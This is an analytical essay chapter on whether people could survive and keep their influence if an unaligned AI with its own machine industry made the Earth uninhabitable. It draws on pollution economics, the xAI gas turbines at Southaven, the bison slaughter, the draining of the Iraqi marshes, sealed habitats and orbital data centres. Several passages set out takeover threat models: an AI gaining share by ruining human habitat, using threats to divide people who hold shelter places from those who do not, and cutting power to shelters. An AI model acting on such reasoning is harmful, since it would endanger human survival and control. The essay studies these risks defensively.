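Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) conducted one of the largest studies of individual factories, using 1.2 million yearly records of American plants from 1972 to 1993. The Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules in counties with dirty air, so they could compare polluting plants under strict and lenient rules. Strict rules lowered productivity, meaning output from the same labour, machines and materials, by 2.6% in the plants that stayed open. The estimated loss rose to 4.8% after they corrected for plants that closed and for price increases that hid falling output.

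In an ordinary economy, a one-time loss of 4.8% sets a factory back by a few years. The same loss would matter more in an industry whose machines build more machines, because each generation would produce the next more slowly, slowing growth by about 5%. Even so, an AI that ignored the rules would need nearly 140 doublings to make up for starting with 1%.

Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang (2020) found a much larger effect in China. The government judged local officials by readings from water-monitoring stations, which detect only pollution released upstream. Officials therefore cracked down on factories just upstream of a station and left those just downstream alone. The upstream polluting factories were more than 24% less productive than the downstream ones, and released less than half as much of the main pollutant. A handicap of 24% would still leave the AI nearly 28 doublings from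 catching up.

The rules in these studies dealt mostly with soot, smog, acid gases and dirty water. They did not require factories to stop releasing carbon dioxide or to limit their heat. By Binder's estimate, giving up fossil fuels would slow the growth of automized industry by about half, which is ten times the American figure. The historical record is therefore good evidence that filters are cheap, but not that people could cheaply keep the climate livable while industry grew sixtyfold.

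### Whether restraint drives industry away

Restraint would also reduce people's influence if industry moved to places with weaker rules. Greenstone (2002) estimated that American counties under strict air rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output over 15 years, compared with counties under lenient rules. Some of that output probably moved to the lenient counties, so the country as a whole lost less. Hanna (2010) tracked American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that stricter air rules at home led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

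Such moves explain little of the improvement in US air quality. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mostly because factories made the same goods more cleanly.

Carbon rules have had similarly mild effects so far. Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2023) compared plants covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar plants outside it. The market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without a measurable loss of profits or jobs. But companies received most of their permits free in those years, and the price was often low, so the result is weak evidence of what deep cuts would cost.

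Environmental restraint probably costs most polluters a little and benefits a few. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict environmental rules can make firms more productive by pushing them to innovate. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018) combined the results of 103 publications on the idea and most often found no significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries and regions than in studies of firms. Nicola Benatti and colleagues (2024) found that tighter rules in the euro area reduced productivity growth among heavy polluters, although large firms with money to innovate gained.

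Human firms also recover part of the cost of cutting pollution because their workers are more productive in cleaner air. Joshua Graff Zivin and Matthew Neidell (2012) found that when ozone fell by 10 parts per billion, farm workers in California produced 5.5% more. *Predicting Public Health Impacts of Electricity Usage* (2025) cites a European Environment Agency estimate that air pollution from large industrial sites does damage worth about 2% of the EU's output. A machine industry would escape nearly all of that damage, so it would have less reason than any human firm to fit a filter. Clean air therefore gives people a small advantage while their economy still depends on human labour.

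### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The race to build AI data centres is a present-day test in which time matters more than the price of filters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, chose an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, for its Colossus data centre. Utilities expected to take years to supply the site with power, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the site was running four months after the first generators arrived, while developers in markets such as Virginia wait more than five years for power.

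Most of those years came from generating power on site, which a company can also do with filters and a permit. Ignoring the rules saved only the time that compliance would have taken. According to a letter from Congressman Frank Pallone to Musk (Pallone, 2026), the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it six months later, after it had already operated 35.

The company then repeated the approach for a larger data centre, Colossus 2, which gets its power from Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. State regulators let portable turbines run there for up to a year without air permits. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the fleet grew from 27 turbines in January 2026 to 69 in July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. The company also applied for a permit for a permanent plant on the same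 site. According to its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), the regulators' review took more than seven months. The company was still building the plant that summer.

Skipping permits therefore gained the company at least six or seven months at each site. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 500 megawatts running seven months early would bring in about $3 billion. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two data centres.

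This delay is longer than the month or so that Christiano guessed an AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable, although paperwork caused much of the delay. Even so, if industry doubled every year, a single seven-month head start would raise a 1% share to only about 1.5%.

The filters would have cost little by comparison. They use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which turns nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that SCR on new turbines costs about $13,000 to $14,000 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed, if the turbines run for 30 years. The fleet releases about 1,900 tonnes a year, so filters for the whole fleet would cost about $23 million a year, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Filters also did not rule out a quick start, since seven of the first eight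 turbines at Southaven had them.

### Who breathes the exhaust

Qiang and colleagues used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps form smog and fine particles. From April to July 2026, levels within five kilometres of the Southaven turbines were about 50% higher than in the two previous years. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines and followed the wind, which makes another source unlikely.

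About 116,000 people live where the increase was greatest. Most of them are Black, and two thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators did not authorise the fleet. The researchers estimated that the fleet's nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss of $49 million by the usual method of valuing risks to life. Turbines without SCR cause nearly all of the damage. The estimate rises to about 8.5 deaths a year when based on a more recent study of how fine particles affect health. It does not include harm from ozone, childhood asthma or the soot that turbines emit directly.

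The emissions are also in dispute. The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, over twice the researchers' figure. The researchers based their figure on how much the turbines had actually run, and gas deliveries to the site were consistent with it.

More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, because the fine particles form slowly and drift for hundreds of kilometres. Over 30 years, SCR on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. Over a one-year stay, it would prevent damage worth less than a fifth of its cost. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, it would reject SCR even over 30 years, and an AI indifferent to people would count none of the harm.

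The gains went to the company, its customers and the firm that leased it turbines, and partly to local government. Southaven's mayor expected more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. Some neighbours sued over the noise, which they say keeps them awake and lowers the value of their homes.

The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over the missing permits. In June the Justice Department intervened on the company's side, after the Defense Department had called the data centre critical to national security, as DiGangi reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). The court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit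 over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

The ruling lets the case continue but does not shut the turbines down. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the penalties for 69 turbines would be at most $8.6 million a day, while Anthropic's payments come to about $41 million a day. A company in a hurry might pay such a fine and keep running the turbines, so a court order to install filters or stop would be a stronger restraint.

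### Data centres across the United States

Southaven is an extreme case, but most data centres draw their electricity from the grid, and the pollution comes from power stations elsewhere. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated which stations generate more electricity each hour because of data centres, and where their exhaust goes. They attributed about 650 early deaths in 2023 to this demand, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers' long-distance damage to air quality*. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data centres used 3.8% of US electricity but caused 5.3% of the deaths from generating it. Death rates were highest in states such as Iowa and South Dakota, far from the largest clusters of data centres in Virginia and Texas.

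Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage in 2025 at $24.6 billion, or about 5% of the data-processing industry's contribution to national output. Greenhouse gases accounted for 80% of it. The other $5 billion or so came from air pollution and corresponds to at most about 500 deaths, fewer than the MIT team found for 2023, although data centres have grown since. Muller assumed that each data centre uses the average mix of power in its region, whereas the MIT team traced the power stations that respond to extra demand, which are often dirtier. Muller also counted only deaths from fine particles, while the MIT team included 137 deaths from smog.

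Muller's total is also uncertain, ranging from $10 billion to $33 billion depending heavily on the price he puts on climate damage. He calculated that if AI raised American output by 0.5%, AI's pollution would cancel only 2.4% of the gain. This comparison includes everyone who gains from AI, but people in Iowa who breathe the exhaust may receive very little of it.

The build-out is also likely to outlast the present rush. Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, describes three gas plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana that their owner is building to run for 30 years. AI now uses far too little energy to support Nolan's warning that its demand for power will leave people "to cook alive in sweltering darkness", but such plants do commit their owners to decades of emissions. Qiang and colleagues cite a count of 189 gigawatts of American gas power in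 development for data centres in mid-2026, nearly twice as much as six months earlier.

### Rules loosened and tightened in 2026

Federal rules have mostly loosened. New national standards published in January let some temporary turbines emit up to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in their exhaust, while Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant at Southaven allows 2. In July, EPA (2026) announced guidance that its acid rain programme does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid.

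The EPA also proposed two procedural changes. One would let developers lay foundations, pipes and wiring before they receive a major air permit (Waters, 2026, *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*). The other would let states decide whether to notify the public and wait 30 days for comments before they approve some permits for smaller polluters. The second proposal drew more than 4,200 comments and was not yet final in early October (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). The EPA said it would empower states, while environmentalists said it would silence communities (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits*). The changes would save developers weeks or months without altering the limits on pollution.

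Most of the tighter restrictions came from courts, states and towns. New York's governor ordered a statewide pause on large new data centres in July, and several local governments imposed their own, Scientific American reports. At least 15 states considered restrictions, but about half of the proposals failed, and Maine's governor vetoed a pause that the legislature had passed. xAI's agreement with Mississippi requires it to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 but does not require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) in the meantime.

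The government defended the turbines on security grounds, which shows how competition can weaken restraint. People who fear falling behind may loosen their own rules, avoiding the slower growth that comes with restraint but suffering the pollution. An unaligned AI could benefit without polluting, because people would be damaging their own habitat to keep up with one another.

### The slaughter of the bison

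One side can win a contest outright by destroying a habitat that only the other side depends on. About 10 to 15 million bison lived on the Great Plains around 1870, and hunters killed almost all of them in little more than ten years, according to M. Scott Taylor (2011). By 1889 about 1,000 were left in North America. Ostler writes in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan* (1999) that the Native peoples of the region lost an essential source of food, clothing and shelter. The settlers had cattle and grain and hardly needed the bison, so the loss hurt them far less.

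*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2022) measures the lasting effects by comparing Native nations that had relied on the bison with nations that had not. The bison-reliant peoples had been among the tallest in the world, but the generations born after the slaughter lost their whole height advantage. By the early twentieth century, their child mortality was 16 percentage points higher than that of other Native nations.

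Income per person in the bison-reliant nations is still 28% lower on average than in the other nations. The study found that differences in farmland, self-government and federal land policy could not explain the gap, and that people with little access to credit had more difficulty moving or learning new trades. The bison-reliant nations may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded, but the sudden fall in height is hard to explain without the loss of their food.

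The slaughter cost the United States very little, because the hide trade paid for it. Tanners in Europe had learned to turn bison hides into industrial leather, and Taylor traced the killing to this invention and the resulting export trade. Other historians, such as David Smits (1994), emphasise that army officers encouraged the hunters to subdue the Plains nations. The hunters lost their livelihood within about a decade, because too few bison were left to hunt.

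Killing the herds also ended the southern Plains nations' legal right to hunt south of the Arkansas River, which an 1867 treaty had granted for as long as there were enough buffalo to justify it. After the army subdued the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches in the war of 1874–75, settlers could move freely into former Native land from central Kansas to central Texas, according to American Heritage's *Prelude To War* (2026).

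The destruction hastened this victory but cannot have decided it alone, because the United States had about 39 million people in 1870, while the three nations together probably had fewer than 10,000. The United States corresponds to the 99% in Christiano's terms, and the nations whose habitat it destroyed correspond to the 1%.

Ranchers and conservationists later rebuilt the herds from a few survivors. North America now has several hundred thousand bison, most of them livestock, with roughly 20,000 to 30,000 in conservation herds. Several Native nations have brought bison back to their land, but fences, farms and towns now cover most of the open range where bison once lived.

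### The draining of the Mesopotamian marshes

Iraq's government deliberately drained the marshes where the Tigris and Euphrates meet, which once covered 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometres. Rebels took refuge there after a failed uprising in 1991, and the government built dams, embankments and canals to divert the rivers. By 2000, more than 90% of the marshes had dried out.

Human Rights Watch estimated in 2003 that the population of the marshes had fallen from more than 250,000 in 1991 to fewer than 40,000. The inhabitants, known as Marsh Arabs, had lived by fishing, growing rice, keeping water buffalo and weaving reeds. Tens of thousands fled to Iran, and many more moved to other parts of Iraq. The army also shelled and burned villages, so we cannot attribute all of the displacement to the loss of water.

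The Iraqi government gave up more to drain the marshes than the United States had given up to slaughter the bison. It had to divert engineers and heavy machinery to the project while the country was under international sanctions, and it lost a fishery that had supplied about 60% of Iraq's freshwater catch. The army could then reach land where boats had been the main transport, and the rebels lost their cover.

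The government could drain the marshes because it controlled the water upstream. The marsh dwellers could not do the same to Baghdad. But the government had already crushed the uprising in the cities, and it used the draining to finish off a weaker opponent. Its victory lasted until 2003, when a US-led invasion overthrew the government.

Residents then began to break the embankments, which could be done in days. Curtis Richardson and Najah Hussain (2006) reported that 39% of the former marshes were under water again by September 2005, helped by two years of heavy snowmelt upstream. Plants, fish and birds returned quickly to many of the reflooded areas. But residents could not guarantee the water supply. Repeated droughts and dams in neighbouring countries have since dried out large areas again, and many families have left for a second time.

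Other countries did little to protect the marshes while Iraq was draining them. The United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from the south in 1992, but the draining continued on the ground. The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but only when one member state makes them to harm another.

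In both cases the destroyers could ruin a region and live elsewhere. They still needed breathable air, a stable climate and harvests, so they had no reason to extend the destruction to the whole planet. Foreign governments could also punish them, as Iraq's rulers had reason to fear. An AI with a self-sufficient machine industry would not need breathable air, a stable climate or harvests, and any threat of punishment would have to come from people. The survivors of both disasters could move to land that still supported life, even if they lived there in poverty. If the whole Earth became uninhabitable, people would have to build a refuge.

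## Sealed habitats: what the experiments achieved

Volunteers in Beijing lived in a sealed building for 370 days, four at a time. They recycled all their oxygen and water and grew most of their food inside. Every sealed habitat so far has relied on electricity, spare parts and some supplies from outside, and no experiment has lasted long enough for a child to be born and grow up in one.

Engineers describe a closed life-support system by its closure, the share of people's daily supplies, by weight, that it recycles. High closure is easier to reach than it sounds because most of that weight is water. Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997) calculated in *Bios-3* that a person needs about 13 kilograms of supplies a day without recycling, including nearly 11 kilograms of water. A habitat that recycled only water would reach 83% closure while still bringing in all its crew's oxygen and food.

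| Habitat | People and time | Oxygen recycled | Water recycled | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | Two or three, up to six months | All | Nearly all | A fifth to about three quarters |
| Biosphere 2 | Eight, two years | Not enough; managers added more | Nearly all | About four fifths |
| Lunar Palace 1 | Four at a time, 370 days | All | All | 73% by dry weight |
| International Space Station | Usually three to seven, since 2000 | About half | 98% | Almost none |

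### BIOS-3

Soviet researchers in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, finished BIOS-3 in 1972 as a step towards bases on the Moon or Mars. It was an underground steel box, 14 metres long, 9 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. Crews lived in it for six months in 1972–73, four months in 1976–77 and five months in 1983–84. Wheat, vegetables and, at first, tanks of algae turned the crews' carbon dioxide back into oxygen. Crews collected the water vapour the plants gave off and purified some of it for drinking.

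Estimates differ on how much of their own food they grew. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*, give 93%, which is hard to reconcile with the dried meat that made up about a quarter of the diet. The daily accounts in Salisbury and colleagues' paper imply 77%. The system also needed 350 grams of fertiliser salts per person per day from outside, because it retained only about 20% of its minerals. The rest ended up in ash, dried faeces and other waste that nobody returned to the crops.

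Metals also built up during the second run. Nickel, chromium, aluminium and lead reached 10 to 20 times their starting levels in the plants and the water that fed them. The metals came from solder, new steel and filters. The levels never became harmful, and the researchers fixed the problem by changing the materials. They had less success with microbes, whose numbers never fully stabilised.

Gitelson and Lisovsky reported that machines had caused every breakdown in many years of experiments. Unlike a tank of algae, which can regrow from one surviving cell, a broken pump cannot repair itself. They concluded that an independent habitat would last only as long as its machinery.

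### Why Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen

Biosphere 2, in Arizona, was much larger and wilder. Its builders spent about $150 million to put a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, marshes, a small ocean and a farm under glass. Eight people moved in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. They were often hungry, and each lost about 10 kilograms at first.

*Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) describes how oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% over the first 16 months. The building held 30,000 tonnes of soil, and microbes in it used oxygen faster than the plants released it. Bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off and locked it up as calcium carbonate, so the plants could not use it to replace the lost oxygen. By January 1993 the crew were breathing as little oxygen as people do at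 around 4,000 metres, and the managers pumped in more.

Biosphere 2 exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside each year. Dempster calculated that a leak of 1% a day would have hidden its loss of oxygen. A successful test in a leaky habitat is therefore poor evidence that people could live there for decades once the leaks were sealed.

According to ecoglobe (2002), an environmental website, 19 of the 25 vertebrate species died out, along with all the pollinators. A second crew of seven lived inside from March to September 1994. The building is no longer airtight.

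### Lunar Palace 1

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has two plant cabins and a living area, totalling 500 cubic metres. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its longest test, in which two groups of four volunteers took turns living inside, for up to 200 days at a time. They grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres of shelves and raised mealworms for protein. Closure reached 98.2%, although more than a quarter of the food, by dry weight, came from outside.

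Small differences between people upset the balance. The second group breathed out about 10% more carbon dioxide than the first, and the gas built up after they moved in. Above 3,000 parts per million, it slowed the plants' growth, so the plants removed even less. The researchers restored the balance by changing the lighting hours and the speed at which waste fermented. In an earlier 105-day test, 69 square metres of plants could support one man and two women but not three men, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*.

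A different Chinese team sealed four people in a habitat in Shenzhen for 180 days in 2016. The habitat had more than twice the growing area of Lunar Palace 1, but the crew grew only 55% of their food. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* reports that the team let in air when oxygen fell below 19%. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that the crew's daily food energy fell from about 2,600 to 2,000 kilocalories by the fifth month.

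NASA planned a similar facility, BIO-Plex, but phased out the programme and has no plans to revive it, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*. Researchers are still analysing samples from the Beijing crews. Wang, Hao and colleagues write in *Temporal dynamics of human gut microbiota* that the stability of gut microbes in such habitats remains poorly understood.

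### The International Space Station

In the 1990s, NASA found that one crop of wheat could supply one person's air for 15 days. It then kept four people in a closed habitat for 30 days. Engineers applied many lessons from these tests to the space station, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*, but the station relies on machines instead of crops.

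In 2023 NASA announced that the International Space Station could recover 98% of the crew's water, including the water in their urine, sweat and breath. Oxygen is harder to recover. The equipment combines exhaled carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make water and methane, then splits the water to release oxygen. It vents the methane into space, and the hydrogen lost with it limits recovery to about half the oxygen in the carbon dioxide.

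People have lived on the station for a quarter of a century, far longer than in any sealed habitat on the ground. They could do so because cargo ships kept bringing food, spare parts and new equipment.

### Generations, illness and spare parts

All these crews were small groups of healthy adults who could go home. The Beijing volunteers were between 24 and 30 years old. One member of the Biosphere 2 crew left for a few hours in 1991 to have surgery on an injured finger, and in January 2026 NASA brought four astronauts home early because one of them needed medical care. A permanent refuge would need its own hospital, its own medicines, and people trained to replace its doctors.

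Dempster wrote that before explorers trusted their lives to a closed system, they would need evidence that dangerous gases would not slowly build up, that they could contain pests and diseases, and that they could make medicines and building materials inside. He thought tests would have to last for years or even decades, and acknowledged that Biosphere 2 had not settled these questions.

Salisbury and colleagues thought complete closure was impossible, because some material always ends up in a form that is too costly to recover. This matters less on Earth than on the Moon, because a refuge on a ruined Earth could still take in nitrogen from the air, minerals from the ground and water from the sea, if robots or people in protective suits could collect and clean them.

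Spare parts are a bigger obstacle, because pumps, lamps and control systems come from the same long supply chains as computers. A refuge of a few thousand people could not make its own chips. A self-sufficient machine industry would free an unaligned AI from its need for people, but it could also maintain people's shelters if aligned AI ran enough of it. People would be in the most danger if only the unaligned AI had such an industry.

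### The energy needed to feed everyone indoors

The shelter people would need depends on the damage. Extreme heat would leave the air breathable, so people would need cooled buildings and protected crops but not recycled oxygen. If someone poisoned the air, filters might be enough. In either case, growing food under lamps would take much more energy than supplying clean air or water.

Fu and colleagues provided between 1,950 and 2,175 kilocalories per person a day, or a steady 94 to 105 watts. We can estimate the electricity needed to grow that much food from the light levels in Lunar Palace 1. If its two plant cabins had equal growing areas and were lit at the middle of their reported ranges, the crops received about 2.5 kilowatts of light per person. Growing a person's whole diet this way would take 3.4 kilowatts of light, which requires a little over 5 kilowatts of electricity if the lamps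 turn 65% of it into light.

Salisbury and colleagues estimated that a full diet for one person would need 8.5 kilowatts of light and 56 square metres of crops. The same lamps would use 13 kilowatts of electricity to produce that light. Their figure is higher partly because it allows for animal products, and livestock may return as little as a tenth of the energy in their feed.

Bacteria that live on hydrogen could make food with much less power. Electricity splits water to produce the hydrogen, which the bacteria use to turn carbon dioxide into protein-rich biomass. Kyle Alvarado and colleagues (2021) calculated that 18% of the electrical energy would end up in the biomass, compared with about 2% for the lamp-lit crops in the Beijing estimate.

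| Basis of the estimate | Electricity per person | For eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria fed on hydrogen | 0.6 kW | 4 terawatts |
| Light levels in Lunar Palace 1 | 5 kW | 42 terawatts |
| Salisbury and colleagues' full diet | 13 kW | 105 terawatts |
| BIOS-3's whole power supply | 130 kW | 1,070 terawatts |

The world now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. BIOS-3 used about 400 kilowatts for three people, mostly for inefficient xenon lamps. If everyone lived in shelters that used as much power per person, the waste heat from the shelters alone would bring the Earth to the lower end of the habitat limit.

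People could not live on bacteria alone. Gitelson and Lisovsky warn that such biomass contains too much protein and too many nucleic acids, which can cause gout and kidney stones. If bacteria supplied half the diet and lamp-lit crops the other half, the total power needed would be about 23 terawatts. The technology is also young. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, opened a factory in 2024 that can make 160 tonnes of bacterial protein a year, which contains enough food energy for fewer than 1,000 people.

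Sunlight could replace the lamps wherever it still reached the ground. Biosphere 2 had 2,500 square metres of farmland for eight people. At that ratio, farms for everyone would cover 2.5 million square kilometres, about a sixth of today's cropland, and would supply only four-fifths of the food people need. But greenhouses overheat and need cooling. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, Biosphere 2's generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per person, even though its crops grew in sunlight.

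### The cost to a larger industry

Nearly all the electricity that lamps use turns into heat inside the shelter. BIOS-3 removed this heat with cold river water, but in a hot climate, refrigeration might increase the power needed by a quarter to a third. Feeding everyone from lamp-lit crops would then take roughly 50 to 140 terawatts.

Feeding everyone this way would take between two and seven times present energy use, which the world could not provide now. If industry doubled three times, it would still take between about a third and nearly nine tenths of all power. If industry grew sixtyfold, enough for its waste heat to warm the Earth by about 2 °C, it would take only 4% to 12%.

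If industry doubled every year, this loss of power would set people back three to ten weeks. The upper end is longer than the one-month delay that Greenblatt thought keeping people alive would probably cause. The delay would happen only once, since the shelters would need no more power as industry grew. A rival that started with 1% of industry and powered no shelters would finish with only about 1.1%.

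The cost hurts people most if they need the shelters early. Solar farms could cause famine by displacing crops before the sixth doubling, while indoor food was still expensive. Until then, protecting the existing fields would be much cheaper.

Today's resources could supply a small refuge. At full output, the gas turbines at Southaven could light and cool crops for about 100,000 people. A refuge meant to last only a few years could use stored food instead of growing crops. At the 924 grams of dry food a day that Salisbury and colleagues allowed per person, 10,000 people would eat about 34,000 tonnes in ten years, which would fit in one bulk cargo ship. Stored food would not be enough if potent greenhouse gases kept the Earth too hot for centuries.

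### Building time and who gets a place

Energy is only part of the cost. Biosphere 2 took about four years to build and cost nearly $19 million per resident. At that price, housing everyone would cost more than 1,000 times the world's yearly output. A prototype's price is a poor guide to the price of mass production, but even at $100,000 per person the total would be nearly seven years of world output. An economy 60 times larger could cover that with about six weeks of output, if its factories were already making the right parts.

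The lamp-lit crops would need between 330,000 and 450,000 square kilometres of growing area, at least 25 times the area of all the world's greenhouses. Builders could stack the crops in layers but would still have to do much of the work before the danger became obvious. In a surprise attack, only the places that already existed would help.

Switzerland has shown that a rich country can build shelters for its whole population. It has about nine million shelter places, most of them built since a 1963 law made shelters compulsory in new buildings. The shelters have thick walls and filters, and people could stay in them for days or weeks. They do not grow food or recycle air, so they are better evidence that a country can find the political will to shelter everyone than that people could survive in shelters long term.

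With fewer places than people, somebody would have to choose who got in. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that a refuge with as few as 100 permanent residents could help humanity survive a catastrophe. That might save the species, but almost everyone else would die. The choice would also weaken people's position against an AI's threats. Those with a place could more safely refuse its demands, while everyone else might prefer to give in. The AI could exploit that division without releasing any poison.

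### Shelters as targets

Shelters would also concentrate the people an attacker wanted to reach. At the upper estimate, a shelter for 10,000 people would give off about 170 megawatts of heat, which infrared satellites could detect. Its power lines, air intakes and cooling pipes would be easier to damage than its walls. BIOS-3 was underground, but its electricity came from a hydroelectric plant about 30 kilometres away.

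The Beijing team cut the power in Lunar Palace 1 for up to four hours. In the dark the plants stopped removing carbon dioxide, and its level rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, then returned to normal within a day of the power coming back. If the power had stayed off and the level had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached 2%, about the highest level in BIOS-3, after roughly three days. Batteries, chemical absorbers and a supply of filtered air would give people longer, but an attacker could keep cutting the power.

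Germs could also get in through deliveries or a damaged seal. In the last BIOS-3 run, the researchers kept the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaked out instead of in. That would also help against an airborne poison, but not against explosives or a contaminated supply crate.

Many small shelters would be harder to destroy than a few large ones, though each would need its own machinery and spare parts. Their safety would ultimately depend on whether aligned AI could defend them or deter an attack. People could probably do both if they still controlled most of the world's industry, but if they had already lost that industry, the shelters would protect them only for as long as the attacker left them alone.

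### Storing people for later revival

Christiano's most extreme answer to human fragility was to store people and revive them once the contest was over. People in storage would need no food, light or breathable air. He expected most people to hate the idea and thought it would almost certainly never be necessary.

No one has ever revived a frozen human. Doctors have frozen embryos and used them decades later, and in 2025 a baby was born from an embryo that had been stored for more than 30 years. Zonghu Han and colleagues (2023) froze rat kidneys for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. A whole person is much harder to cool and rewarm evenly than an embryo or a kidney. Scanning human brains to make digital copies is also far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons,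 while a human brain has about 86 billion.

Embryos could preserve the species but would not save anyone now alive. Frozen adults could not supervise the AI guarding them. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that he had in mind an aligned AI with instructions like earning its user money and making sure the user stays in control of it, but a frozen user could not control it until someone revived them. A small group could stay awake in shelters to give instructions, but everyone else would have to trust that group as well as the AI.

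Freezing people for storage would help only in a narrow range of cases. If people had time and a large industry, they could feed everyone indoors using a modest share of that industry's output. If an attack came without warning, they would have no time to freeze billions of people. Storage would help if the danger came slowly, shelters remained scarce and the technology already worked. These limits give some support to Christiano's view that people will almost certainly not need it.

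## Moving industry or people off the Earth

Shelters would keep people alive on a damaged planet, but within reach of whoever damaged it. Moving computing and heavy industry into space might keep the Earth habitable, and moving some of the population there might put them out of reach of the damage. Companies are already spending money on the first idea because they want cheap electricity for AI. The second has made much less progress, with a record 19 people in orbit at once in September 2024.

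### Orbital data centres at the end of 2026

Only small experiments have flown so far. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite launched in 2025 with one Nvidia AI chip, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites that have run a language model in orbit. Google launched the first prototype of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prototype carries four AI chips and has a kilowatt of solar power. The chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time because they are hard to cool, and the radiators are among the satellite's heaviest parts. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

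SpaceX plans a much larger system, called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) says each would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average. The full system would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX hopes to begin launching in 2027 or 2028, and the licence requires the first satellite by 2033 and the last by 2040. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600 satellites.

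Even the full Starmind system would do little to keep the Earth habitable. It would use less than a five-thousandth of the power at the lower end of the habitat limit, and today's data centres use less than 0.3% of the world's energy. To protect the climate from a fast-growing industry, people would also have to move mines, smelters and factories. Those are harder to move than computers, whose output weighs nothing and can be sent to the ground by radio or laser.

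### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat as infrared light. Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, cited here from Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates the radiator area as

A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)

P is the heat to remove, ε is how well the surface emits heat, η is the effective share of its view that is open to space, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67×10⁻⁸), T is the radiator's absolute temperature, and q is the heat each square metre absorbs from its surroundings.

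With ε at 0.9, η at 0.85 and the radiator at 350 kelvin (77 °C), each square metre emits 651 watts. If the radiator absorbs no heat, it needs an area of about 1.5 square kilometres (10⁹ / 651 square metres) to emit one gigawatt. Turyshev's more realistic base case requires 2.5 square kilometres of radiator and 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels per gigawatt.

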